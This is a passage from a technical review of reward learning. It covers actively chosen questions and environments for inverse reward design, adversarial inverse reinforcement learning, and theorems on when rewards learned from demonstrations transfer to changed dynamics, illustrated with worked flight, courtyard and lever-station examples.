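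Now suppose the program offers Alice two rewards that both ignore stops, so the $7 flight loses its advantage. One reward counts only the price and picks the $6 flight. The other also gives overnight flights a weight of −3 and picks the $8 flight. Alice likes neither flight but slightly prefers the $8 one, so she chooses the reward that leads to it. Both flights have one stop, so her answer means that $n$ is at least 2.

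The program could not have learned this from her original reward, because the $7 flight wins whichever way she ranks the other two. If she always names her favourite among ten options, there are only ten possible answers, but if she compares them two at a time, the program can eventually learn which of the 3,628,800 possible rankings is hers.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

To pick a question, Mindermann and colleagues use *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the answer will reduce the uncertainty about the true reward. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which for possibilities with probabilities $p_i$ is

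$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. The expected information gain of a question is

$$\mathcal{H}[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{w^*}\big[\mathcal{H}[\text{answer} \mid w^*]\big]$$

The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of Alice's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward $w^*$, averaged over the candidates for $w^*$.

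Suppose Alice's penalty for a stop is known to be 5 points, and the program assigns equal probability to penalties of 0 and 3 for an overnight flight. It models her choices with the usual formula, with $\beta = 1$. If the overnight penalty is 0, the $6 flight is worth −11 and the $8 flight −13, so she picks the reward leading to the $8 flight with probability $e^{-13}/(e^{-11}+e^{-13}) = 0.119$. If the penalty is 3, the $6 flight is worth −14 and the probability is 0.731. The average probability is 0.425, which gives her answer an entropy of 0.984 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. Once the penalty is known, the entropy is 0.527 bits if it is 0 and 0.840 bits if it is 3, an average of 0.684. The expected information gain is therefore 0.984 − 0.684 = 0.30 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to determine the penalty.

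| Flights that the two rewards lead to | Chance of the dearer flight if $n = 0$ | Chance of the dearer flight if $n = 3$ | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $7 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 bits |
| $7 and $8 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.02 bits |
| $6 and $8 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.30 bits |

The best question leaves out Alice's favourite flight. The probability that she minds overnight flights rises from 0.5 to 0.86 if she picks the $8 flight and falls to 0.23 if she picks the $6 flight.

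A program that used only the first term would choose questions whose answers it couldn't predict. It might offer her two flights that differ only in airline, because she would pick between them at random. Both terms are one bit in that case, so the gain is zero.

### Small sets of rewards, and sliders

The simplest kind of question is a short list of rewards. Finding the best list takes a lot of computation, because a pool of only 100 rewards contains about 75 million lists of five. Mindermann and colleagues start with a random reward and repeatedly add the one that most increases the expected information gain, which takes fewer than 500 evaluations.

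Short lists also remove most of the computation in inverse reward design. The normalising constant sums over every reward the designer could have chosen, which is only five rewards for a list of five. The program plans once for each reward in the pool before the session starts and stores the results, so it needs no planning while Alice answers. It can use a small pool because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. The pool limits only the questions, so the inference can still consider a much larger set of possible true rewards.

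When the rewards in a list differ in many weights at once, they may lead to behaviour that is bad in quite different ways, and Alice may find it hard to say which is worse. In a *feature query*, the program fixes most of the weights and asks her to set one or a few. With stops fixed at 0 and price at −1, she could move a slider for the weight on overnight flights. The program would switch from the $6 flight to the $8 flight once that weight fell below −2, and she would choose a value below that. Choosing which weights to leave free and what values to give the others took the program a few seconds per question on one graphics processor, even at the most compute-intensive settings.

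The designer could instead compare two trajectories directly, as many methods ask people to do. Mindermann and colleagues prefer to ask about reward functions because there are usually far fewer of them than trajectories. They also argue that each trajectory she sees is the best one for some reward function, so it should make more sense to her than random behaviour. Their experiments don't compare the two kinds of question.

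### Twenty questions in simulation

The experiments used a flight-shopping domain, with 100 flights described by 20 randomly generated features, and a 10 × 10 grid world with 20 objects, where the robot had to get near the "hot" objects and away from the "cold" ones. The robot asked 20 questions in a single training environment. After each answer, it planned with the posterior mean in 100 test environments, and the researchers measured its regret. Most experiments used a million candidate true rewards.

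An experiment compared small questions with ordinary inverse reward design, with the candidate reward functions cut to 10,000 so that the designer could in effect choose among all of them at once. It repeated the ordinary method 20 times, although a designer would normally use it once. The designer's first choice from the full set was more useful than a choice from a short list. But short lists led to lower regret after as few as five questions, even though the program picked them at random. The ordinary method kept returning to the best behaviour in the training environment, which it had mostly identified already.

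Lists chosen by information gain did substantially better than lists chosen at random. The advantage grew over time because a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains. The quick way of building lists did as well as searching over 10,000 random ones.

The true reward does not have to be linear, even if all the rewards in the questions are. Alice might mind an overnight layover much more than the separate penalties for a layover and an overnight flight add up to. No linear reward can express this, but each one still leads to a particular flight, and Alice's choice between those flights can reveal her preference. In one experiment the true reward had hundreds of such interactions, and questions about linear rewards were enough to recover it well. When the program wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still had high regret.

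A simulated designer gave all the answers, using the same formula and the same $\beta$ of 0.5 that the inference assumed. Longer lists lowered total regret in these tests, but the simulated designer chose as carefully from long lists as from short ones, which people may not do. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to run user studies later. They also acknowledged that the lava problem remains, because no question can reveal the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks, and suggested actively designing the environments as well.

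### Proposing the environment

He and Dragan do this. Engineers usually revise a reward when they come across an environment where it fails, sometimes after the robot is in use. Assisted reward design looks for that failure during development. Each round has five steps:

1. The designer writes a reward for the current environment. She can also write one for all the environments so far, or a separate one for each, as in the divide-and-conquer method.
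2. The program represents its posterior by 500 candidate rewards, called *particles*. It weights each by how well it explains what she wrote, then draws 500 again in proportion to the weights, so that likely candidates appear several times and unlikely ones drop out.
3. It draws 64 environments at random from a large development set.
4. For each one, it calculates how much the entropy of the posterior would fall, on average, if she wrote a reward for it.
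5. It shows her the environment with the largest expected fall.

Step 4 requires predicting what the designer would write, which depends on the true reward. To keep this manageable, the program assumes in turn that each candidate is the true reward and that the designer would write exactly that candidate. It also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a pair of environments that would be more informative together than any single choice.

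Planning for 500 candidates in 64 environments takes 32,000 planning runs per round. This took four minutes on a single cloud machine because He and Dragan wrote their driving simulator to plan 500 trajectories at once. Doing the runs one at a time, at their measured speed of 2.57 per second, would take about three and a half hours. The fast version needs differentiable dynamics and rewards, which many robot tasks don't have.

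The random draw in step 3 can also miss rare failures. The development set held about 274,000 environments, and each round considered 64 of them, fewer than one in 4,000. If a failure shows up in only one environment in 4,000, the chance that any of the 64 shows it is about 1.6%. He and Dragan leave more efficient search to later work.

### Roads that look easy

The test task was a simplified lane merge, in which a car had to reach the leftmost of three lanes. The road also had two traffic cones and two other cars driving at constant speed. The reward had six weighted features, such as speed, control effort, and distance from other vehicles. Environments differed in the cars' starting positions and the placement of the cones.

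He and Dragan compared their method with two simpler ways of choosing the next environment: picking at random, and picking the hardest-looking road, with difficulty measured as the sum of the inverse distances to each car and cone. A simulated designer with a known true reward answered for nine rounds. Across six random starting environments, the proposed method led to lower regret than either alternative (p < 0.05), whether the designer wrote one reward for all environments or a separate one for each. Planning with the posterior mean also beat using her latest reward as written. The simulated designer was much less reliable than the inference assumed ($\beta$ was at most 0.1, but the inference used 1), which makes the test somewhat harder than if the two had matched.

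The roads it proposed often looked easy. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. The roads that looked hardest tended to resemble one another and often caused no failure, probably because earlier rewards had already dealt with crowded traffic.

This can happen in the courtyards. After the designer's two rewards, the robot assigned a probability of 0.709 to a grass weight of −2 and 0.291 to a weight of −1. Suppose the next courtyard has the usual shortcut over one cell of dirt and two of grass, and a detour of 30 cells through a maze. The robot would learn nothing from the designer's reward for this difficult-looking courtyard, because it takes the shortcut under both weights, as would any designer. If the detour is only four cells long, the robot avoids the grass when the weight is −2 and crosses it when the weight is −1, so this simpler courtyard has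 an expected information gain of 0.13 bits.

An informative environment is therefore one where the remaining candidates disagree about what to do. The single reward the robot currently uses has a good chance of being wrong there, so the method finds failures without searching for them. He and Dragan checked this by dividing the regret in each proposed environment by the average regret over the deployment environments. Of the three methods, theirs had the highest ratio.

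### Fourteen experts and seven checks

He and Dragan used the same lane merge in their study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards over four rounds with each method of choosing environments, in varied order. In an earlier version from 2020, He and Dragan answered the questions themselves without knowing which method had produced them.

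A program scored each drive by adding up seven kinds of violation over every time step: driving too fast, driving too slowly, steering or accelerating too hard, hitting a car, hitting a cone, leaving the road, and being in the wrong lane during the merge. Rewards written for the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments.

The environments could also have been chosen by counting broken rules and giving the designer those where her current reward led the car to break the most. He and Dragan say that this is common in industry, but argue against it. When the experts rated how badly the car behaved on each proposed road, the car had broken none of the seven rules in the cases they rated worst. In several of these it narrowly missed another vehicle. Tailgating doesn't break any of the rules either. A rule can also count sensible driving as a violation,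 since braking hard is uncomfortable but sensible when there has been an accident ahead.

This argument also weakens the study's main result. If the most useful discoveries pass all seven checks, counting violations can't show whether those discoveries led to better rewards. The experts' ratings show that the proposed roads exposed bad behaviour, but they don't measure how good the final rewards were.

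Fixed scores have the same weakness when a language model writes and revises the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes 67 humanoid policies trained this way to walk or crawl. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's authors watched videos of the policies and judged the movement in all nine unnatural.

### Information that changes nothing

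Learning more about the reward does not always improve behaviour. A robot that already avoids lava will act the same whether the true weight on lava is −10 or −100. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner that requests demonstrations to maximise information about the reward may ask for them in states it already knows to avoid.

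Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that information gain doesn't account for where the robot will use the reward. The question about the $6 and $8 flights had an information gain of 0.30 bits, but it is useless if Alice's program will only buy from an airline that doesn't fly at night. Their method starts with a set of trajectories or comparisons typical of deployment. For each possible answer to a question, it draws pairs of rewards from the updated posterior and measures how similarly the two rewards judge that set. It then asks the question expected to make those judgements most similar, so differences between rewards that would never affect a judgement don't influence the choice. In a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot, and a language task, this beat information gain by up to 85% at learning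 rewards that transfer to new domains.

But the method needs a good sample of deployment behaviour, and He and Dragan chose information gain partly because the designer doesn't have one. If the robot knows the reward exactly, it can plan well anywhere. Information gain is safer when the deployment environments are unknown, though some of the questions it selects will be about things that turn out not to matter.

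### Choosing both at once, and telling people why

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The robot draws a varied set of candidate rewards from its posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in different environments, such as by moving the objects on a table or changing the surface of a street, and keeps the environment with the most informative pair.

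In their user study, 25 people answered six questions per task. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping a coffee cup away from electronics, so that the learned reward could be compared with a true one. The table shows the median correlation between the two.

| How the questions were chosen | Coffee on a cluttered table | Delivery through streets |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
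| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories near the current best guess, in one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The differences were statistically significant except between CRED and random choice on the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. In simulation, random trajectories in random environments did well on the street task, perhaps because they didn't have to reach the goal and so covered more combinations of terrain. People found these trajectories harder to interpret, which supports Mindermann and colleagues' expectation that behaviour is easier to judge when it is the best for some reward.

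In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot use a person's demonstrations to sort features into three groups: those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero, and discards its estimates for the neglected ones. Choosing questions by information gain then favours the neglected features without further adjustment. In simulation, starting from these adjusted weights improved the learned reward by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with standard questioning. Because a person who is watching for the wrong thing may still give a poor answer, the robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about.

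In a study with 12 people, the adjusted starting point and the explanations each helped significantly, and they helped more together. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, which it would normally have to work out. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward learned with explanations improved at first and then got worse, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

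### What the development environments have to contain

All of these methods choose questions or environments from a set that somebody has already defined. In the flight example, every question is about the flights used in training. If none of those were overnight flights, every question would have zero expected information gain about overnight flights, so the program would never ask about them. Tung and colleagues can replace asphalt with grass only because grass is on their list of surfaces.

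He and Dragan note in a footnote that their method works best when the development set is vast and includes every scenario the robot will meet, and that if deployment is drastically different, the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their experiment easily met this condition. The deployment roads had the same two cars and two cones as the development roads, and differed only in that the cars started closer to the robot. The experiment therefore tests whether the method finds the revealing cases in a set that contains them, which a designer can't do by hand with 274,000 environments.

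Once somebody notices a missing feature, the designer can add it to the reward, and the program then recalculates the posterior from every reward she has written, with the extra weight included. Liampas handles missing situations in a similar way, by grouping the environments a robot meets in use into batches and asking the designer the same question in each environment of a batch. In simulated grid worlds, this recovered the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when each batch introduced new features. Questions in a single environment came close after about 50 answers but never fully recovered the true reward. Asking for one answer to cover a whole batch failed because the posterior never settled on a reward.

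Under this scheme, the robot has to encounter lava before it can ask the designer about it. Until the designer answers, the robot has only its prior and whatever caution its planner applies.

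## When a reward learned from demonstrations survives changed dynamics

A learned reward can fail on new terrain, such as lava, or on familiar terrain whose dynamics have changed, such as the path beside the courtyard's pond when it is icy. Rewards learned from demonstrations are especially vulnerable to changes in dynamics, because a person's actions depend both on what she wants and on what those actions do in the environment where she demonstrates.

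### One behaviour, many rewards

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states, which is easiest to picture as a station with two levers. At station S, lever a sends a robot to site A and lever b sends it to site B. From either site the robot can only return to S. Returning from A earns a point, returning from B loses one, and pulling a lever earns nothing. An expert therefore always pulls lever a. But a different reward explains her behaviour just as well:

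| Step | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pull lever a | 0 | +1 |
| Pull lever b | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

A round trip through A totals +1 under both rewards, and a round trip through B totals −1. If someone rewires the station so that lever a leads to B and lever b leads to A, a robot with the true reward switches to lever b, but a robot with the alternative keeps pulling lever a. After ten trips, the second robot has gained 10 points under its own reward but lost 10 under the true reward, where it could have gained 10, so its regret is 20.

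The alternative differs from the true reward by *potential shaping*:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, at most 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The *potential* $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. In the example $\gamma = 1$, and the potentials are 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B. Each step adds the potential of the state the robot enters and subtracts that of the state it leaves, so the intermediate potentials cancel along a trajectory. Every trajectory from the same starting state changes by the same amount, and the best behaviour stays the best. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 theorem that no other kind of change to a reward preserves the best behaviour under all dynamics.

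The formula would still have worked after the rewiring. Because it includes $s'$, pulling lever a at the rewired station scores 0 + (−1) − 0 = −1, and the robot would switch levers. The alternative reward fails because it scores the lever pulled instead of the state the robot reaches, so its values still reflect the old wiring. Any reward that scores only states and actions can have this fault.

More demonstrations at the same station don't help, because an expert who likes site A and an expert who likes lever a behave identically there. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case in terms of how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in her reward. Where the response is zero, no number of demonstrations can determine that part of the reward. This happens with potential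 shaping and with the rewards of states the expert could not have reached.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues address this by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. The learner can then assign reward to site A but not to lever a.

Their method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), trains a classifier and a policy against each other. The classifier tries to tell the expert's steps from the robot's, and the policy learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. In the simplest version, the classifier computes the probability that a step came from the expert as

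$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)}$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the robot's policy gives to the action and $f$ is a learned function. When training succeeds, the robot behaves like the expert and $f$ equals the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes the action. Used as a reward, that $f$ just pays the robot for copying the expert, lever and all. So Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two parts:

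$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the reward and depends only on the state, while $h$ accounts for the shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and meet a further condition, and the true reward depends only on the state, then $g$ converges to the true reward plus a constant. The learner then keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

Fu and colleagues tested this in two simulated tasks where the dynamics changed after learning. In a small maze, a point had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the other task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs, where higher is better.

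| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL, policy reused without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

GAIL copies the expert's behaviour without recovering a usable reward. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, worked poorly even when the environment stayed the same, so its low scores are weak evidence about transfer.

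In the maze, training on the state-only reward worked almost as well as training on the true reward. The ant trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, which no other method taught it to do, but it scored only 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a standard running task with a simulated "half-cheetah", AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward, compared with 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions and 1,811.2 for the expert. A state-only reward can't directly favor some actions over others, for example to save effort.

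### When the restriction is enough

The guarantee for state-only rewards depends on the training dynamics. Fu and colleagues call two states *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Their condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states.

The lever station fails this condition. A and B are linked because S leads to both, but no state leads to both S and A. Suppose the learner adds a potential of 5 at A and B and 0 at S. The resulting reward depends only on the state and gives 5 points at S, −4 at A and −6 at B. Round trips still total +1 and −1, and the reward still works after the rewiring. But if the next station lets the robot wait at S, the learned reward gives 5 points for each step of waiting and the true reward gives none, so the robot never leaves. The learner could have ruled this reward out if the expert had been able to wait and had chosen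 not to.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the linking condition too strict and too hard to check. They replace it with a condition on the matrix $P$, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts:

$$\text{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal S| - 1$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. They describe the condition as necessary and sufficient, and prove that large random transition matrices almost always meet it. They conclude that when AIRL transfers badly, the cause is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training.

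A two-state environment shows that the condition isn't sufficient. Whatever the robot does, it lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 and in state 1 with probability 0.25. The matrix $P - I$ has rank one, as required, and the two states are linked. But because the actions have no effect, an expert whose reward depends only on the state has no reason to prefer either action, so her demonstrations fit a state-only reward and its negation equally well.

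The matrix $P$ averages over the expert's actions, so it doesn't show whether different actions lead to different states. The random-matrix result concerns the same averaged matrix, so it doesn't address this either. Fu and colleagues' linking argument works when the dynamics are deterministic, because if two actions then lead to different states, those states must have equal potentials. When the outcome is partly random, two actions can lead to the same average potential even though the states they lead to have different potentials.

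### Two experts and a reward that is exactly backwards

A second environment can reveal what the first one hides. If the lever expert also demonstrated at the rewired station, she would pull lever b, and the learner could discard the reward for lever a. Earlier work gave a condition for when two environments are enough, assuming that the learner knows both experts' policies perfectly:

$$\text{rank}\left[E - \gamma P^0,\; E - \gamma P^1\right] = 2|\mathcal S| - 1$$

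The matrices $P^0$ and $P^1$ hold the two dynamics, and $E$ copies each state's value to all the actions available there. The columns of each block span the shaping changes that have no effect on demonstrations in that environment. When the condition holds, the only reward changes that have no effect on demonstrations in either environment are added constants, which do not affect the best behaviour if the task goes on indefinitely.

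*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how little this guarantees when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations. Its example has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and a true reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The experts follow the maximum-entropy rule, so they choose better actions more often but not always.

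The first expert acts in the environment just described, where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 regardless of the action. In the second environment that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to $0.25 + \beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) Suppose the learner infers a loss of 1 point per step in state 1, the opposite of the true reward. This inferred reward fits the first expert perfectly. It also fits the second almost perfectly when $\beta$ is small, because her actions then hardly affect the next state. The rank condition still holds for every $\beta$ above zero.

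In a third environment, action 0 keeps the robot in state 0, action 1 takes it to state 1, and nothing takes it out of state 1. A robot with the true reward soon moves to state 1. A robot with the opposite reward, starting in state 0, stays there about 96% of the time at each step. If both starting states are equally likely, it loses about 4.81 points on average. All of the loss comes from starts in state 0, where it collects 5.9 of a possible 15.5 points, including the maximum-entropy objective's bonus for varied behaviour. The paper prints a different rule for this environment, in which action 0 leads from state 1 to state 0 and every other choice leads to state 1. That rule would give a loss of only about 1.13, so it is probably a misprint.

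The experts' choices in state 0 of the second environment show why the learner can go so wrong. The last column gives roughly how many of those choices the learner must see to tell the true reward from its opposite with a 5% chance of error.

| $\beta$ | Expert takes action 1, true reward | Expert takes action 1, opposite reward | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 130,000 |
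| 0.1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 63.6% | 35.3% | 30 |

The rank condition guarantees only that the three rows would be equally good with unlimited data. With a few hundred observations, the first row is nearly useless and the last is ample. Because the condition is either met or not, it doesn't capture this difference.

### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the condition with an angle between subspaces. In each environment, the undetectable changes to the reward form a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) of the space of all rewards. If the subspaces of two environments meet at a wide angle, small errors in each environment still leave the reward nearly determined. If they are almost parallel, a reward can be far from the true one while staying close to the rewards that fit each environment.

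*Principal angles*, ordered from smallest to largest, describe the relative position of two subspaces. The first is zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is positive exactly when the earlier rank condition holds, but its size also matters. In the two-state example, it is about 0.4° at $\beta = 0.01$, 3.8° at $\beta = 0.1$ and 22° at $\beta = 0.5$.

Suppose that under the learned reward, each expert falls short of the best possible score by at most $\hat\varepsilon$. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, the robot loses at most

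$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of the true reward, where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Compared with a right angle, an angle of 10° makes the bound about 66 times weaker, and an angle of 1° makes it about 6,600 times weaker.

The bound is very loose as a practical guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.9, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and the usual amount of randomness in the expert's choices, two of the factors in $\eta$ and $\sigma$ multiply to about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. They also find that transfer becomes harder as experts become more consistent, because an expert who always takes the best action reveals nothing about how much better that action is than the others.

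Their experiment supports the direction of the result. In a simulated grid, wind sometimes pushed the agent one cell off course. The learner saw between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each of two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. The researchers then tested the learned reward in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than it had during the demonstrations. The learned rewards transferred better to both tests when the winds in the demonstrations were stronger, which made the two experts' environments more different. The experts were simulated and followed the model exactly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the model of the person is wrong.

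Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert in one environment works approximately in other environments whose undetectable reward changes are close to those of the first, as measured by the largest principal angle. This angle is small when the dynamics change only slightly.

### Why a slight change can be enough to defeat a reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that demonstrations from one environment don't guarantee that the learned reward leads to the right behaviour in an environment with different dynamics. This holds even if the dynamics differ in only one state, however small the difference.

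If a reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and the action, another undetectable change is possible. Reward can be moved between the action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

On the dry path in the courtyard, a move east succeeds 95 times in 100, and otherwise the robot slips and stays in place. Suppose the learned reward adds a bonus of 100 points for a successful move east from one cell and a penalty of 1,900 for a slip there. The average is 95 − 95 = 0, so the expert's behaviour fits this reward as well as it fits the true one. If slips rise to 6 in 100, the average becomes 94 − 114 = −20, and the robot will take long detours to avoid that move. With the signs reversed, the move earns an average of 20 points, and the robot will keep returning to repeat it. Both rewards fit the demonstrations, and larger bonuses and penalties make both errors worse.

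Skalse and Abate measure the disagreement between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the training environment, all the rewards that fit an expert who follows the maximum-entropy rule are at distance 0 from one another. Once the dynamics change, rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be at distance 1.

A changed discount factor has the same effect, except in environments where the choice of action never affects the next state. Suppose the learner adds a potential of 1,000 to a parking bay, with a discount factor of 0.9. Entering the bay then adds 900 points, and each step spent there subtracts 100. For a robot that enters and stays, the discounted penalties total 900, so the potential has no net effect. If the robot's designers use a discount factor of 0.91, the penalties total 1,011 and the robot avoids the bay. At 0.89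 they total only 809, and the robot parks there for no reason.

### What separates the two results

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about what a reward can be and how to measure an error.

One difference is that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large the learned reward can be and measure the loss in points of true reward. If rewards in the courtyard example had to stay between -19 and 19 points, the largest possible bonus for the move would be 1 point, and the extra slips would distort its average by only 0.2. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores the overall size of a reward, so the limit doesn't affect it.

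Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's rewards also differ in scoring states and actions but not outcomes. In their two-state example, suppose the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in another, regardless of the action. These dynamics are very different, but the same changes to the reward are undetectable in both, so a reward on states and actions that fits a maximum-entropy expert in one environment transfers perfectly to the other. A reward that scores outcomes can fail there, as it can after any other change of dynamics.

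Skalse and Abate consider demonstrations from one environment, but the strongest positive result uses demonstrations from two. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also keep the discount factor fixed, so their guarantees don't cover the parking bay.

A designer can choose some of these assumptions. The state can often include the outcome. For example, if the state records whether the robot is in the pond, a reward that penalises being in the water needs no separate score for slipping in. Limiting the size of rewards is easy, but the limit has to leave room for very bad outcomes. In the courtyard, the true penalty for grass was 100 times the one the designer wrote. The linear rewards in earlier sections also avoid much of the ambiguity, because a few features can express only a few kinds of shaping, but those features have to include everything that matters.

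### Choosing one reward for a known destination

Often the designer knows where the robot will be used next, so she doesn't need a reward that works under all dynamics. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, for example when a car learns from drivers on a closed test track and then operates on city streets. The learner has demonstrations from the first environment and records of what actions lead to in the second, without any rewards. The dynamics, the discount factor and the randomness of the agent's behaviour may all differ between the two.

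A straightforward approach estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then plans with it in the new environment. Any error in the estimated reward carries over into the planning. Hao and colleagues solve both steps together, as one system of equations. With unlimited data the two approaches give the same answer. With limited data, small errors in solving the first environment's equations have no first-order effect on the joint solution, so halving such an error roughly quarters its effect. Both approaches still have errors from too few records of either environment's dynamics. The joint method also needs the demonstrations to cover the situations that the robot will meet under its new policy. Hao and colleagues report that experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

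Solving the equations jointly doesn't remove the ambiguity, so the method still has to select one of the rewards that fit. Hao and colleagues use an *anchor*, which fixes in advance the average reward of one step in each state under some chosen policy, much as economists set the value of buying nothing to zero. The choice of anchor can decide whether the reward transfers. At the lever station, suppose the anchor sets the rewards for lever b and both returns to zero. Lever a then gets all 2 points of the expert's preference for the trip through A, so after the rewiring the robot pulls lever a and goes to B. If the anchor instead sets the returns from A and B to +1 and −1, the method recovers the true reward, but the designer has supplied most of the answer herself. The guarantees that Hao and colleagues prove apply to whichever reward the anchor selects.

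Lazzati and Metelli's average of all the rewards that fit the expert minimises average regret and needs no anchor. Suppose every reward at the lever station lies between −1 and +1, and all the combinations that fit the expert are equally likely. The average then gives 0.5 points each to lever a and the return from A, and −0.5 each to lever b and the return from B. After the rewiring, a trip with lever a scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and a trip with lever b scores −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The robot is indifferent, which is reasonable because the expert may have cared about the lever or about the site.

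The state-only restriction makes the robot pull lever b, which is right if she cared about the site. Each method has to add something the demonstrations don't determine, whether a restriction, an anchor or a range of likely rewards. One demonstration at the rewired station would show which lever she wants the robot to pull. In Villin and colleagues' method, the learner chooses the dynamics under which it asks for a demonstration.

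## Collecting demonstrations in several environments

A demonstration at the rewired lever station is useful because the two explanations of the expert's behaviour predict different choices there. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a maze version. An agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it whenever this adds no extra steps. Both explanations fit its behaviour in the first maze. The learner then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. If the agent discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.8, as in their experiments, seven extra steps shrink a reward to 21% of its value, so y must be worth at least 21% as much as x.

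The learner keeps only the rewards that fit the demonstrations in every maze. The right mazes can remove all but two kinds of ambiguity, which always remain because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every square, never changes what the agent does.

Amin and Singh tested this in 10 × 10 grid mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. The learner saw what the agent would do from every square. To choose each new maze, it sampled ten layouts and picked the one that would most shrink the set of rewards consistent with the agent's behaviour, assuming that behaviour turned out to be the least informative possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. With only one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best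 of 100 layouts.

### When the learner sets the tasks, and when it doesn't

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends the idea to a person whose underlying reward stays the same from task to task. Each task adds its own known reward. For example, a task might reward parallel parking, while the driver's unstated preferences include not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The goal is to infer the unstated preferences.

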